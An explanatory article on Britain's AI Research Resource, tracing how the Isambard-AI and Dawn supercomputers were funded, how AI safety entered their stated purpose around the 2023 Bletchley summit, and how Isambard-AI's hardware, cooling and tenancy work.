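# The UK AI Research Resource: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the safety case for public supercomputers

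## Public AI computing in Britain before the safety summit

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of AI supercomputers that the British state funds and that approved researchers and companies use for free. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, describes it as a partnership between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and several universities and technology companies. Its first two machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Ministers announced the AIRR in March 2023 as an investment in research and economic growth. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they tripled its budget and gave it the further purpose of helping researchers make advanced AI safe. Researchers outside government had been pressing for something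 like this since the summer of 2022.

States have owned supercomputers, machines in which thousands of processors work on one problem together, since the first ones appeared. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, trace this public ownership to American defence money and to national laboratories that simulated the climate and nuclear weapons. AI has changed who owns the biggest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems built since 2019, found that companies' share of total performance had grown rapidly while the share of governments and universities shrank. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and cost about $7 billion in hardware alone, more than any university spends on a computer.

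Advocates of public computing want their country to keep up in a race between states, and they want universities and smaller firms to have some of the computing power that the largest companies have. Davies and Vipra point out that these aims are in tension. Critics reply that hardly any AI infrastructure is independent of the biggest American and Chinese firms, so a public programme may strengthen those firms.

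### Compute, GPUs and FLOPs

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), in which a panel of experts proposed the AIRR, defines the noun "compute" as processing power, memory, storage and networking put together on a scale beyond everyday computers. The chip that matters most for AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of task, a few at a time, while a GPU, first designed for drawing images, does thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits neural networks, which consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the results, over and over. "Accelerator" is the wider word for GPUs and other chips specialised in this way.

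Shared GPU facilities measure usage in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a researcher who occupies ten GPUs for a day has used 240 GPU-hours.

FLOPS, with a capital S, measures a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second. One such operation, a FLOP, is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A leading smartphone in 2023 ran at about a trillion FLOPS. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion FLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS, or a billion billion operations a second. Frontier, the American machine that led the world ranking when the panel wrote, ran at 1.1 exaFLOPS.

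A figure in FLOPS means little unless you know how precise the numbers being calculated are. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Scientists who simulate the weather or an aircraft engine generally want 64 bits, because they repeat their calculations so many times that small rounding errors can grow and spoil the result. Neural networks can be trained with less precision, because the numbers inside them are rough estimates that the training process keeps correcting.

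Computers can calculate much faster at lower precision. Eight 8-bit numbers can travel from memory to processor in the space of one 64-bit number. The circuit that multiplies two numbers also grows roughly with the square of their length, so many short multipliers fit in the space of one long one, and makers of AI chips devote much of the silicon to short multipliers. The same computer therefore has very different speeds at different precisions. The review lists Leonardo, a European machine in Italy, at 175 petaFLOPS in one place and at 10 exaFLOPS of "AI performance" in another, which is 57 times as high. Precision accounts for most of the gap but probably not all of it, because the lower figure was measured on a standard test, while manufacturers usually quote AI speeds as theoretical maximums. British ministers later described the AIRR in "AI exaFLOPS", and those figures are not comparable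 with the speeds in an ordinary supercomputer ranking.

### The Future of Compute Review

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the review at London Tech Week in June 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led it. The other members were Sue Daley of the trade body techUK, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh University and Anne Trefethen of Oxford University. The panel published its report on 6 March 2023.

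Britain had 1.3% of the world's computing capacity in November 2022. In 2005 it had been level with Japan. None of the 25 fastest machines in 2022 was British. ARCHER2, Britain's most powerful public system, ranked 28th at about 20 petaFLOPS, and Frontier was 56 times as fast.

These comparisons come from the Top500, which ranks machines by 64-bit speed, so they describe conventional supercomputing better than they describe AI. The OECD has noted that there is no standard measure of a country's AI computing. The review's count of chips is a better guide. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100s, the leading AI chip of the preceding years: 456 in one national system, 320 in Cambridge and 208 in a regional machine called Baskerville. Leonardo had 14,000, which scientists in every field shared. In 2022 Meta was using 21,400 for its own AI work.

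One case in the report illustrates the shortage. Researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind had found a way to approximate the central equation of quantum chemistry with a neural network, which required 850,000 GPU-hours. They got those hours from a German supercomputer. Supplying them in Britain would have fully occupied every publicly available A100 in the country for 36 days.

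In Recommendation 6a, the panel called on the government to set up a "UK AI Research Resource" by summer 2023 with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators, along with datasets and skilled staff. It based the figure of 3,000 on the existing supply, what other countries were buying and what a serious training run requires. Its example of such a run was BLOOM, a large language model that French researchers had trained on 384 A100s over four months. That took roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours, which 3,000 similar chips could complete in a little over two weeks if the work divided perfectly. The proposed machine was large by academic standards but a seventh the size of what Meta already had. Anthropic, the AI company, had suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 chips to compete with private laboratories.

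Under the panel's plan, any British AI researcher would get enough computing time for small experiments. Larger projects would apply through frequent competitions open to any British organisation, including companies. The deadline was very tight. The panel cited suppliers' estimates that the largest class of supercomputer would take about 18 months from contract to working machine. It suggested renting commercial cloud capacity in the meantime.

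The panel gave research and growth as its reasons. Academics without GPUs were leaving for companies or other countries, and those who stayed relied on free computing time that private firms could withdraw. One public research council expected £466 million of spending on supercomputers to return between £3 billion and £9.1 billion to the economy. The panel told ministers that Britain could not become the "AI superpower" they wanted without the hardware.

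The panel wrote very little about risk. In a passage about academics who lose some independence because they depend on industrial partners, it added, "This also has implications for oversight and safety", but did not say what the implications were. A single paragraph much later discusses the subject and says that "compute-intensive applications of AI pose novel risks". There the panel wrote that the government "may wish to consider" ethics and safety oversight of the research, and that spending on compute could support work on technical ways to monitor its large-scale use. None of the ten recommendations addresses these points.

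In the same chapter, the panel also argued that without adequate computing, Britain could not steer the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in line with its own values. This argument is closer to what ministers would say at Bletchley Park. It concerns national influence and could support either a safety programme or a purely commercial one, and the panel did not choose between them.

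### The Spring 2023 Budget

The government responded nine days later. On 15 March, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, told the House of Commons that he was committing around £900 million "because AI needs computing horsepower", as Computing reported in *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. A week later, George Freeman, a minister at DSIT, said in a written answer that the investment was subject to approval of a business case (*ICT*, 2023, reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

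The £900 million covered two projects, an exascale computer and a smaller one for a separate AI machine. The panel had made a separate recommendation for the exascale computer, which would be able to perform at least one exaFLOPS. Its main users would be scientists running simulations, though the panel wanted it to contain AI accelerators as well. In Times Higher Education's *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, a group of academics complained that they could not work out whether ministers planned a distinct AI machine or merely meant that the exascale computer would be good at AI. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*, which named Edinburgh as the likely home of the exascale machine, refers to "a separate artificial intelligence (AI) research resource".

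The AIRR's share was £100 million, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the UKRI announcement that tripled that sum in November. This left about £800 million for exascale.

By a rough estimate, the £100 million in the Budget was in the right range for a machine of the size the panel recommended, without much margin. *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung's (2022) written evidence to the panel, gives the launch price of an Nvidia server with eight A100 chips as a little over $199,000. At that price, 3,000 chips would have cost about $75 million before any spending on buildings, electricity, staff or the network between servers.

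Ministers gave the same reasons as the panel. In *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*, DSIT listed the computers among measures meant to create jobs and growth, and wrote that they would help researchers understand climate change, discover drugs and "maximise potential in AI". The Budget document mentioned the launch of ChatGPT and Google's announcement of its rival, Bard, according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget*. It also repeated the panel's point that British AI researchers needed large numbers of accelerators to stay competitive. DSIT's account of the computing programme does not mention dangers from AI.

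### The safety argument from outside

Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung had told the panel about those dangers in August 2022, in evidence sent on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford. They wrote that the computing used to train notable AI systems had been doubling every six months, and that every system to set a new record since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. They worried about this "compute divide" partly because it left fewer people outside the companies able to examine the most powerful models. BLOOM, a model that anyone could download, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run. Without access to machines of that size, an academic cannot study how a large model fails, whether it treats people fairly, or what inside it produces a given behaviour.

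Heim and Anderljung wanted the panel to consider whether academics would do better with money than with a supercomputer, since they could spend the money on staff or data if they lacked those. They also mentioned, in favour of buying machines centrally, that a national buyer could negotiate lower prices and that university purchasing rules make large orders difficult.

A second group, which included two Anthropic employees, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, made a similar case. Their submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), asked for more academic computing, "especially" for beneficial applications and for research on AI safety and security. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute sets the interests and incentives that shape the technology. They also asked the government to monitor how AI developers use compute, because it offered information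 about risky projects and a means of intervening in them.

The finished review adopted the first half of this advice but almost none of the second. Heim and Anderljung replied jointly with Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Girish Sastry of OpenAI in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They welcomed the proposed AIRR but called the report a "missed opportunity" because it did not address how to ensure that people use compute responsibly. They noted that it acknowledged novel risks only in a short paragraph, with no practical recommendation attached. The criticism is slightly harsh, since the panel did suggest research into monitoring, but none of its ten recommendations addresses these risks.

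Proponents of governing AI through its hardware argue that compute is easier to control than algorithms or data, which anyone can copy. Large quantities of advanced chips sit in a few places, are easy to count and are hard to duplicate. A government could therefore watch the handful of projects that use enormous amounts of compute and leave everyone else alone.

Under tiered access, larger awards from the AIRR would bring more scrutiny. A student who wanted a few hundred GPU-hours might face only an ordinary application, while a group that wanted enough to train a large language model would also have to demonstrate responsible use or submit to outside review. Heim and Anderljung's evidence reasons that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more good and more harm, and that a funder can count the compute in advance. But this is only a tendency, and a model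 trained with relatively little compute can still be dangerous. In one of their own examples of misuse, scientists had an AI system for discovering drugs look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, and it came up with several that it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Such a specialised model needs far less computing than a large language model, so a rule based on GPU-hours could easily have let it through.

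For cases like that one, they had a different remedy, which they called structured access. The owner keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The owner can then see how people use the model and block some uses. In their joint response, Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that the AIRR use this arrangement to give academics access to private companies' frontier models.

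They wrote that public computing is valuable partly because it lets academics scrutinise the leading models, but conceded that access to the models themselves might achieve this "more directly". Having 3,000 GPUs in a university does not give researchers access to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. It does let them study models that anyone can download, and train smaller models of their own for experiments. An API usually lets researchers question a frontier model but not see the numbers inside it, which they would need to trace how the model reaches its answers. Anyone who defends the AIRR as a safety measure therefore has to say which of these kinds of research they have in mind. The panel had also suggested in passing that public facilities could host companies' models for selected users, but it left this out of Recommendation 6.

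The joint response also contained two proposals about private computing. Companies would have to report any training run above some very high threshold, and might one day need a licence for it. A voluntary trial could come first. The five researchers quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that governments should have insight into runs above a certain scale. Firms that rent out computing would have to carry out "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering. Before selling a very large amount of compute for AI development, a provider would establish who the buyer was, and might also consult a blacklist or look into whether the sale would assist human rights abuses.

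The AIRR could not have implemented the reporting rule, because it has no authority over what companies train on their own machines. Customer checks were meant mainly for commercial providers, though any public facility that approves its users already does a mild version of them. The AIRR's designers could have adopted the other two ideas, tiered access and model access, themselves. UKRI's November 2023 announcement of the AIRR's first phase mentions none of the four, though this is weak evidence because an announcement is not a full set of access rules. In February 2025 Davies and Vipra were still recommending that governments "explore" conditions on access to public compute, and their aim was to stop private interests from capturing the benefits, not to prevent dangerous research. On this evidence, it is hard to credit the AIRR with adopting any of the four. The one specific safety provision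 in UKRI's announcement was priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's research team on AI risk.

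## The November 2023 funding increase and its safety promise

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the larger budget on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley Park summit. Her department began its press release, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, by saying that the Taskforce and leading British researchers would get supercomputers "to analyse the safety of advanced AI models". Reuters reported much the same in *Britain to invest 300 million pounds in AI supercomputing* (2023). But in the sentence about tripling the money, the department gave the purpose of the increase as "to further boost UK AI capabilities".

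### What ministers promised, and to whom

Most of the promises applied to every approved user. Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build Isambard-AI in Bristol with about 5,000 Nvidia chips, and Dell and the small British firm StackHPC would deliver Dawn in Cambridge with over 1,000 Intel chips. UKRI said a shared layer of cloud software would let researchers use both machines at once. DSIT named drug discovery and clean energy as uses for the whole resource, and fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling as targets for Dawn.

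The promised thirtyfold increase in capacity is hard to check. DSIT compared the new machines with Britain's "current largest public AI computing tools", while UKRI compared them with the country's entire AI supercomputing capacity, and neither explained its calculation. The Future of Compute Review had counted 984 A100 chips in three public systems, so 6,000 new chips would be about six times as many. For a thirtyfold increase, each new chip would have to be about five times as fast as an A100. If the baseline was the largest single system, which had 456 A100s, each would have to be a little over twice as fast. Both are plausible for newer chips running at low precision. DSIT also promised that Isambard-AI would be ten times faster than Britain's fastest machine, at over 200 petaFLOPS. That fits ARCHER2's 64-bit speed of 20 petaFLOPS, so the thirtyfold and tenfold figures in the press release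 probably use different measures of speed.

DSIT told the public that the machines would be running from summer 2024, with Dawn ready within two months. The grant terms for Isambard-AI were more cautious. They described summer as a "shared ambition" and set 30 September as the delivery date for the main system, with research expected to begin in December.

The press release made two promises to safety researchers. The Taskforce would have "priority access" for its work on risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the resource would "support" the new AI Safety Institute (AISI). The next day, 2 November, ministers gave AISI priority access too, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that went to Parliament, repeats this. The change probably means little, because the Taskforce became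 AISI that same day and its research team kept the priority access it already had.

Nobody explained what priority access meant. On a shared supercomputer, it might mean that a team's jobs run before other people's, that the operator reserves a block of GPUs for the team, or that the team has first claim when officials allocate the year's computing hours. These options differ greatly in value. Being at the front of the queue helps with short, urgent tests, but a team planning to train on a thousand GPUs for a month would much rather have the reserved block.

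The amount of computing time was just as unspecified. Isambard-AI ended up with 5,448 GPUs, which could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. One per cent of that is about 477,000 GPU-hours, or 54 GPUs running day and night. That is less than half of what the French researchers had used to train BLOOM. A quarter would be almost 12 million GPU-hours, enough for a large research programme. Either share could be described as "priority access". In March 2024, ministers still only intended to publish a plan for managing access, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*.

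The promise also covered only the government's own team. An academic who wanted to study how language models deceive people got the same offer as one who wanted to design a drug. "Leading British researchers" would be able to test models for safety, but DSIT announced no competition, fund or allocation for researchers outside government to do so.

### How safety entered the documents

Two months earlier, on 7 September, the government's own AI safety team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published its first progress report. The report, written by the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, did not mention the AIRR. One of the Taskforce's core goals was to give researchers in government the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. For computing, it was working with No10 Data Science, a team in the Prime Minister's office. The Taskforce wanted to fine-tune models (train existing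 models further on a smaller set of examples) and do interpretability research (study the calculations inside a model).

Six days later, DSIT named Bristol as the site of the AIRR in *Bristol set to host UK's most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*. The computer was meant to help researchers get the most out of AI and to assist with "critical work into the potential and safe use of the technology". Donelan praised the Taskforce's "mission-critical work" as one use of the machine. A paragraph at the end covered the coming summit, but the announcement did not mention priority access or suggest that safety was a reason for building the computer.

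In its notice of 1 November, UKRI added the words "frontier risk mitigation" to the September phrase. The AIRR would now support "critical work into frontier risk mitigation and the potential and safe use" of AI. The same three words appear in the grant terms for Isambard-AI, which refer to a funding agreement of 23 October. Frontier risk was therefore added to the machine's official purpose between mid-September and the summit, while the older wording around it was kept.

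Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did not link the supercomputer to safety in his speech on AI six days before the announcement. He may not yet have known of the link, or may not have thought it worth making. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) divided his plan into safety at home, the international summit, and the economic opportunities. In the part on safety, he discussed the £100 million Taskforce and the new institute but not computers. He mentioned the "almost a billion pounds" for a supercomputer in the third part, between visas for talented workers and quantum computing. He wanted the best entrepreneurs to start their AI companies in Britain.

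The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) made the fullest safety argument for Isambard-AI in its second progress report, published on 30 October. It complained of a "compute divide" between industry and everyone else, a term Heim and Anderljung had also used in their evidence to the review. Companies had agreed in June to give the Taskforce access to their models, but Hogarth wrote that this was "only one part of the picture", since a state that wanted to understand AI safety also needed the hardware for large interpretability experiments. The Taskforce had therefore "supported" DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, which it said would "fundamentally change" the projects its researchers could take on.

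Heim and Anderljung had made much the same case on behalf of academics, and it is more specific than anything in the ministerial announcements. But Hogarth did not say what support the Taskforce had given. It could have advised on the technical specification or pressed the Treasury for more money, and only the second would show that safety concerns made the resource bigger.

The safety language seems to have come from DSIT and the Taskforce inside it rather than from the people who would run the computers. In the University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023), the project's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, looked forward to work on robotics, big data, climate and drug discovery. Neither he nor the executives from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia mentioned safety. The university's one paragraph on the Taskforce matches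 the government's almost word for word. Tom Griffin, who led the AIRR for UKRI, compared AI to the industrial revolution and said that British scientists needed the tools to explore it. The university later adopted some of the safety language. *Isambard-AI* (2024), its technical paper on the machine, lists "AI safety and trustworthiness" among its keywords, though the abstract is about speed, storage and software.

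Nitarshan Rajkumar, an official who had interrupted a doctorate in AI to advise Donelan, worked on both programmes. Hogarth's first report describes him as the only frontier AI researcher in the department in June 2023, with a material influence on its investments in safety. When he left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating AISI, the summit and the AIRR, among other things, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, credits him with co-creating the summit and "the UK's supercomputing programme".

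These accounts come from Rajkumar and people who admired his work, and their dates conflict. Hogarth says he joined DSIT in April 2023, a month after the Budget that funded the AIRR, but two years of service would put him in government in the summer of 2022, when the review was just starting. If Hogarth is right, Rajkumar could have influenced the expansion but not the original decision. Either way, Rajkumar, who cared a great deal about frontier AI risk, was advising the minister while officials chose the machines and enlarged the budget.

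### The grant terms for Isambard-AI

The university's grant terms are better evidence than a press release, which commits people to little. The University of Bristol has published Schedule 4 of its grant offer letter as the *Isambard AI Project Description*. The Treasury funded the grant, which runs for 75 months, from October 2023 to December 2029. This covers building the computer and operating it for five years, with an option for a sixth.

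The schedule lists three things for the university to deliver. The first is 168 AI accelerators attached to Isambard 3, a separate supercomputer that Bristol was already installing. The second is the main machine, with about 5,300 more accelerators. The third is "ongoing support" for the computer, to enable "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profit research organisations, the wider academic community and public bodies such as the Taskforce.

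This clause requires the university to spend the grant on keeping a working machine that people can use for these kinds of research. The university could not take the money and then refuse on principle to support safety researchers. But it only has to "enable" the research, so if no safety researcher used Isambard-AI for a year, Bristol would still have met the terms as long as the machine and its staff were available to any who came. The clause does not specify a number of GPU-hours or a percentage for safety research, or whose jobs run first. It also does not define AI safety or require the university to measure how much safety research takes place.

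The word order also does little to help safety researchers. "Particularly" singles out AI safety within frontier risk mitigation, but the clause ranks neither above general academic research, which it joins to them with "and". The letter also uses the definition of "research" in the OECD's Frascati Manual, which includes experimental development, so work towards a new product can qualify as well as a scientific study.

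The schedule omits priority access, which ministers announced at about the time the grant began. It also omits companies, although UKRI had promised access for industry. Schedule 4 is only one part of the offer letter, and other parts could contain conditions on use. The more likely explanation is that the university was never going to decide who got time. When UKRI sought sites for further machines in January 2024, it told applicants in *Host sites for the next wave of UK government AI infrastructure* (2024) that DSIT would "retain responsibility for the access policy" and that hosts would follow policies set by the department.

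If DSIT had the same power over Bristol, the safety promise depended on an access policy that ministers could set and revise without changing the grant. They could have given AISI half the machine, or let the priority lapse without putting the university in breach of Schedule 4. UKRI's draft criteria for choosing the new hosts covered experience, the site, and value for money and sustainability, but not safety research. This omission is weak evidence of lost interest in safety, since a host with no say over access has little reason to plan for one group of users.

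### Reconciling the sums

The figures published in November 2023 add up to £300 million: £225 million for Isambard-AI and, according to ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding*, £75 million for Dawn. DSIT and UKRI did not publish the Dawn figure in their announcements, and it looks high. It comes to about £73,000 for each of Dawn's 1,024 GPUs, compared with £41,000 for each of Isambard-AI's, even though Isambard-AI's grant included staff, electricity and site costs for years of operation. The £75 million may have included money for a second phase of Dawn, which ITPro said was expected in 2024.

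Later official figures differ. In February 2025, a notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), described the AIRR as "a £250m project" made up of the investments in Cambridge and Bristol. If Bristol's share was still £225 million, only £25 million would remain for Cambridge, or about £24,000 a GPU, a more ordinary price for hardware. This split is a guess, because the notice gives no breakdown. The £250 million is hard to treat as a correction of the earlier sum, because four months later the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) again referred to the "first £300 million phase".

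The highest figure covers a longer period. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a guidance page updated in June 2026, the state "will have invested" more than about £350 million in the two clusters by 2030. The OECD's entry on the AIRR repeats the number, but it follows the government's account too closely to be an independent check. Some of the increase may come from the £36 million of upgrades in Cambridge that the government announced in January 2026. Adding that to £300 million gives only £336 million, however, and no official account connects the upgrades to the higher total.

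So ministers committed £300 million in November 2023, and they expect the two sites to have cost £350 million by 2030. The £250 million figure remains unexplained.

It is also unclear how much of the increase was new. In March 2023 the government had already committed £900 million to the exascale computer and the AIRR. Asked a year later how much of the £900 million it had allocated, the minister Andrew Griffith replied that £300 million was going to the AIRR, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. This suggests that the £300 million was part of the £900 million. If so, ministers tripled the AIRR's funding by taking £200 million from the exascale project's share, and total public spending on computing did not rise. But DSIT had called the funding "new investment", and Griffith did not explicitly say that the £300 million came from the £900 million.

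### Did the summit enlarge the resource?

The government's new concern with AI safety may have made the AIRR bigger than it would otherwise have been, or ministers may have taken a research computer they were already buying and presented it at Bletchley Park as a safety measure.

The timing favours the first explanation. The AIRR's funding rose from £100 million in March to £300 million on the opening day of the summit, and the agreement behind the Bristol grant dates from nine days before the summit. Between March and the summit, the government set up a team that publicly argued for more computing and claimed a part in launching the machine. Frontier risk appeared in the grant terms as well as the speeches, and a department that only wanted a slogan would not have needed to include it in the terms. The commitment also outlasted the summit. The 2025 notice for a contract to evaluate the AIRR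 lists "safer AI" among the programme's objectives, after scientific output, a skilled workforce and wider adoption. The AI Security Institute, as AISI has been called since February 2025, advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the exascale programme.

Much of the increase in Bristol may have gone on the full cost of a computer that officials had already decided to buy, which is a problem for this reading. On 20 August 2023, ten weeks before the summit, the Telegraph reported that officials were close to ordering up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs for the AIRR, according to Rosenvinge's *UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips*. Isambard-AI was announced in November with about 5,000. If the newspaper was right, officials were already planning a machine of roughly that size when the public budget was still £100 million. That would have allowed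 £20,000 a chip, with nothing left for a building, staff or power.

Dawn, the visible addition in November, does not fit the funding's safety promise well. DSIT expected it to be running within two months, so Cambridge and its suppliers must have started work well before the summit. DSIT listed its uses as fusion, healthcare and climate.

The August report does not rule out safety as an influence, since the government had announced the Taskforce in April and won promises of model access from AI companies in June. Officials negotiating with Nvidia that summer may well have had the Taskforce's needs in mind. But the first progress report, written a few weeks later, shows the Taskforce seeking computing from Downing Street. The review had also recommended at least 3,000 accelerators solely to support research and growth, and the same reasons could have led the government to raise the number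 to 5,000 as other countries bought more.

The second reading explains more of the record. The government already had a recommendation, a site and probably an order size when safety became prominent in the AIRR's official purpose, and the new wording came with no reserved computing time. The word "label" is a little unfair, though, because the government's safety team gained a claim on the machines that it did not have in September. The summit may also have led to faster approval or more money than an ordinary spending round would have. The business case for the extra £200 million would show whether officials justified it by the needs of safety research or by the price of the hardware.

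## Isambard-AI: design, delivery and capacity

The size of Isambard-AI depended on how much electricity was available at its site, a car park in Bristol. At the start of July 2023, the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could find space, power and staff for a large AI machine within twelve months. Simon McIntosh-Smith, Sadaf Alam and Christopher Woods of the Bristol team describe what followed in their technical paper, *Isambard-AI*. The university was already building Isambard 3, a conventional supercomputer with about 55,000 processor cores, in a prefabricated data centre on the edge of the city. The site had room for a second machine and up to 5 megawatts (MW) of power. In mid-July Bristol offered to host 3,000 GPUs, the minimum that the Future of Compute panel had recommended.

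DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August. After a few weeks of talks, DSIT asked for the largest machine the 5 MW could power, and on 13 September it announced the award. Bristol then ran a quick procurement, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won in mid-October. HPE and Nvidia found they could fit 5,448 GPUs within the 5 MW limit, which allows about 918 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else that draws power.

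These dates fit the Telegraph's report that officials were planning a machine of roughly this size well before the summit. In the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, McIntosh-Smith values each chip at around £25,000. Prices may have been different in 2023, but at that price 5,448 chips would cost about £136 million, more than the AIRR's whole public budget at the time. The Bristol team writes that ministers announced the computer shortly before the summit and "hence" safety research is a priority.

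### How the machine works

Isambard-AI is built from Nvidia's GH200 "Grace Hopper superchips", each of which joins a 72-core CPU (Grace) to an H100 GPU (Hopper). In most AI servers these are separate components, and the GPU can spend time waiting for data from the CPU. Inside the superchip, data can move between them at about 900 gigabytes a second and with less energy.

Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, each a complete computer made of four superchips. The four chips in a node can all address its 864 gigabytes of memory, including 384 gigabytes of the fastest kind, which is attached to the GPUs. A single node has just enough GPU memory to run BLOOM, a large open language model. A safety researcher who only wants to question a model of that size, or look at the numbers inside it, therefore needs one node, less than a thousandth of the machine.

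Training a large model from scratch takes many nodes at once. Typically, each GPU works through different examples, then all the GPUs must combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step. A slow network would leave thousands of expensive chips idle. HPE's Slingshot network therefore gives every superchip its own connection, which carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second.

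Training also needs large, fast storage, because a run reads a huge dataset and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Isambard-AI's main store holds about 20 pebibytes (roughly 23 million gigabytes) on flash drives and can supply up to 2,500 gigabytes a second.

The hardware had to fit on a strip of car park 35 metres long and under 16 metres wide at the National Composites Centre, an engineering research centre on a science park. HPE packed 440 GPUs into each of twelve cabinets, compared with 32 in a similar Nvidia design. A cabinet this dense can draw up to 400 kilowatts. Liquid flows through metal plates against the chips and carries the heat to coolers outside, because air cooling would be very inefficient at that power.

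The liquid does not have to be very cold, so in Bristol's climate the outside air can provide most of the cooling. In *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*, Alam, Moore and colleagues (2025) expected the coolers to consume water only when the temperature rose above 19°C, about 11% of the year, and to use up to 3.67 million litres annually, enough to fill one and a half Olympic swimming pools. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, cooling adds only about 6% to the computer's electricity use.

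The data centre consists of modules built and tested in a factory, then lowered into place by crane. Builders can prepare the ground while HPE assembles the computer elsewhere. The science park also offered a planning decision in about eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. At the first of these data centres, Bristol went from a bare concrete slab to a working supercomputer in two weeks.

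### Access for newcomers, and protection for sensitive data

On a traditional supercomputer, a researcher logs in through a text-only terminal, writes a script that describes the job, and submits it to a queue. Many AI researchers have never done this. They learned on rented cloud computers, where they open a web page and start typing code. The Bristol team designed Isambard-AI for these researchers. Users sign in to a web portal with a university account and can open a Jupyter notebook, a browser page that runs code a piece at a time and shows the results. They can also bring containers, which package a program with all the other software it needs. Users can still log in through a terminal and submit job scripts.

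AI software changes every few weeks, while the operators of a traditional supercomputer might update its system twice a year. Bristol therefore chose management software that lets staff upgrade parts of the system often. It can also divide the machine among "tenants", groups that each control their own nodes as if they had a separate computer.

This division also protects sensitive data. The network hardware labels each tenant's traffic and blocks any traffic between tenants. Users can neither see nor change the labels. A smaller storage system of about 3.5 petabytes can keep tenants' files apart, and some nodes have their own drives so confidential data can stay out of the shared store. Administrators must use strong authentication and receive only the permissions their jobs require. The site has fences, cameras and biometric locks. The team had "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage"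 in mind, as well as the needs of medical and industrial users.

Much of this was unfinished when the team described it in April 2024. The software then offered what its makers call soft separation between tenants, and a harder kind was planned. In June 2025 the operators were still working towards the certifications for a "trusted research environment", a locked-down workspace for confidential data, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the company Prima Mente was using the machine to study Alzheimer's disease with blood test data from the NHS.

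Strong separation could also matter for AI safety. If a public facility hosted companies' models, as the Future of Compute panel had suggested, a company would want to be very sure that nobody could copy a model worth billions. The Bristol team does not mention this use. Its hardware could support it, but a company would still need convincing that its model was secure.

### "10 times faster" and "30 times"

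McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report in *Isambard-AI* that the machine delivers over 21 exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, for training language models, and about 250 petaFLOPS at 64-bit precision, for scientific simulations. The 8-bit figure is about 84 times the 64-bit figure.

The 8-bit speed is a theoretical maximum that assumes about 4 petaFLOPS from each GPU. Nvidia's H100 reaches that only in a mode that skips zeros and requires half of the numbers in one of the matrices it multiplies to be zero. Most training runs do not use this mode. Without it, the limit is about 11 exaFLOPS, and real programs run well below that.

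Isambard-AI's 64-bit speed was measured with Linpack, the program used for the TOP500 ranking, which makes a computer solve an enormous set of linear equations. TOP500 lists a measured speed of 216.5 petaFLOPS and a theoretical speed of 278.6. The team's figure of 250 petaFLOPS was an estimate from before the main machine existed. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, records in his notes, also titled *Isambard-AI*, that the test used only 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes. At the same speed per node, the whole machine would have reached about 234 petaFLOPS.

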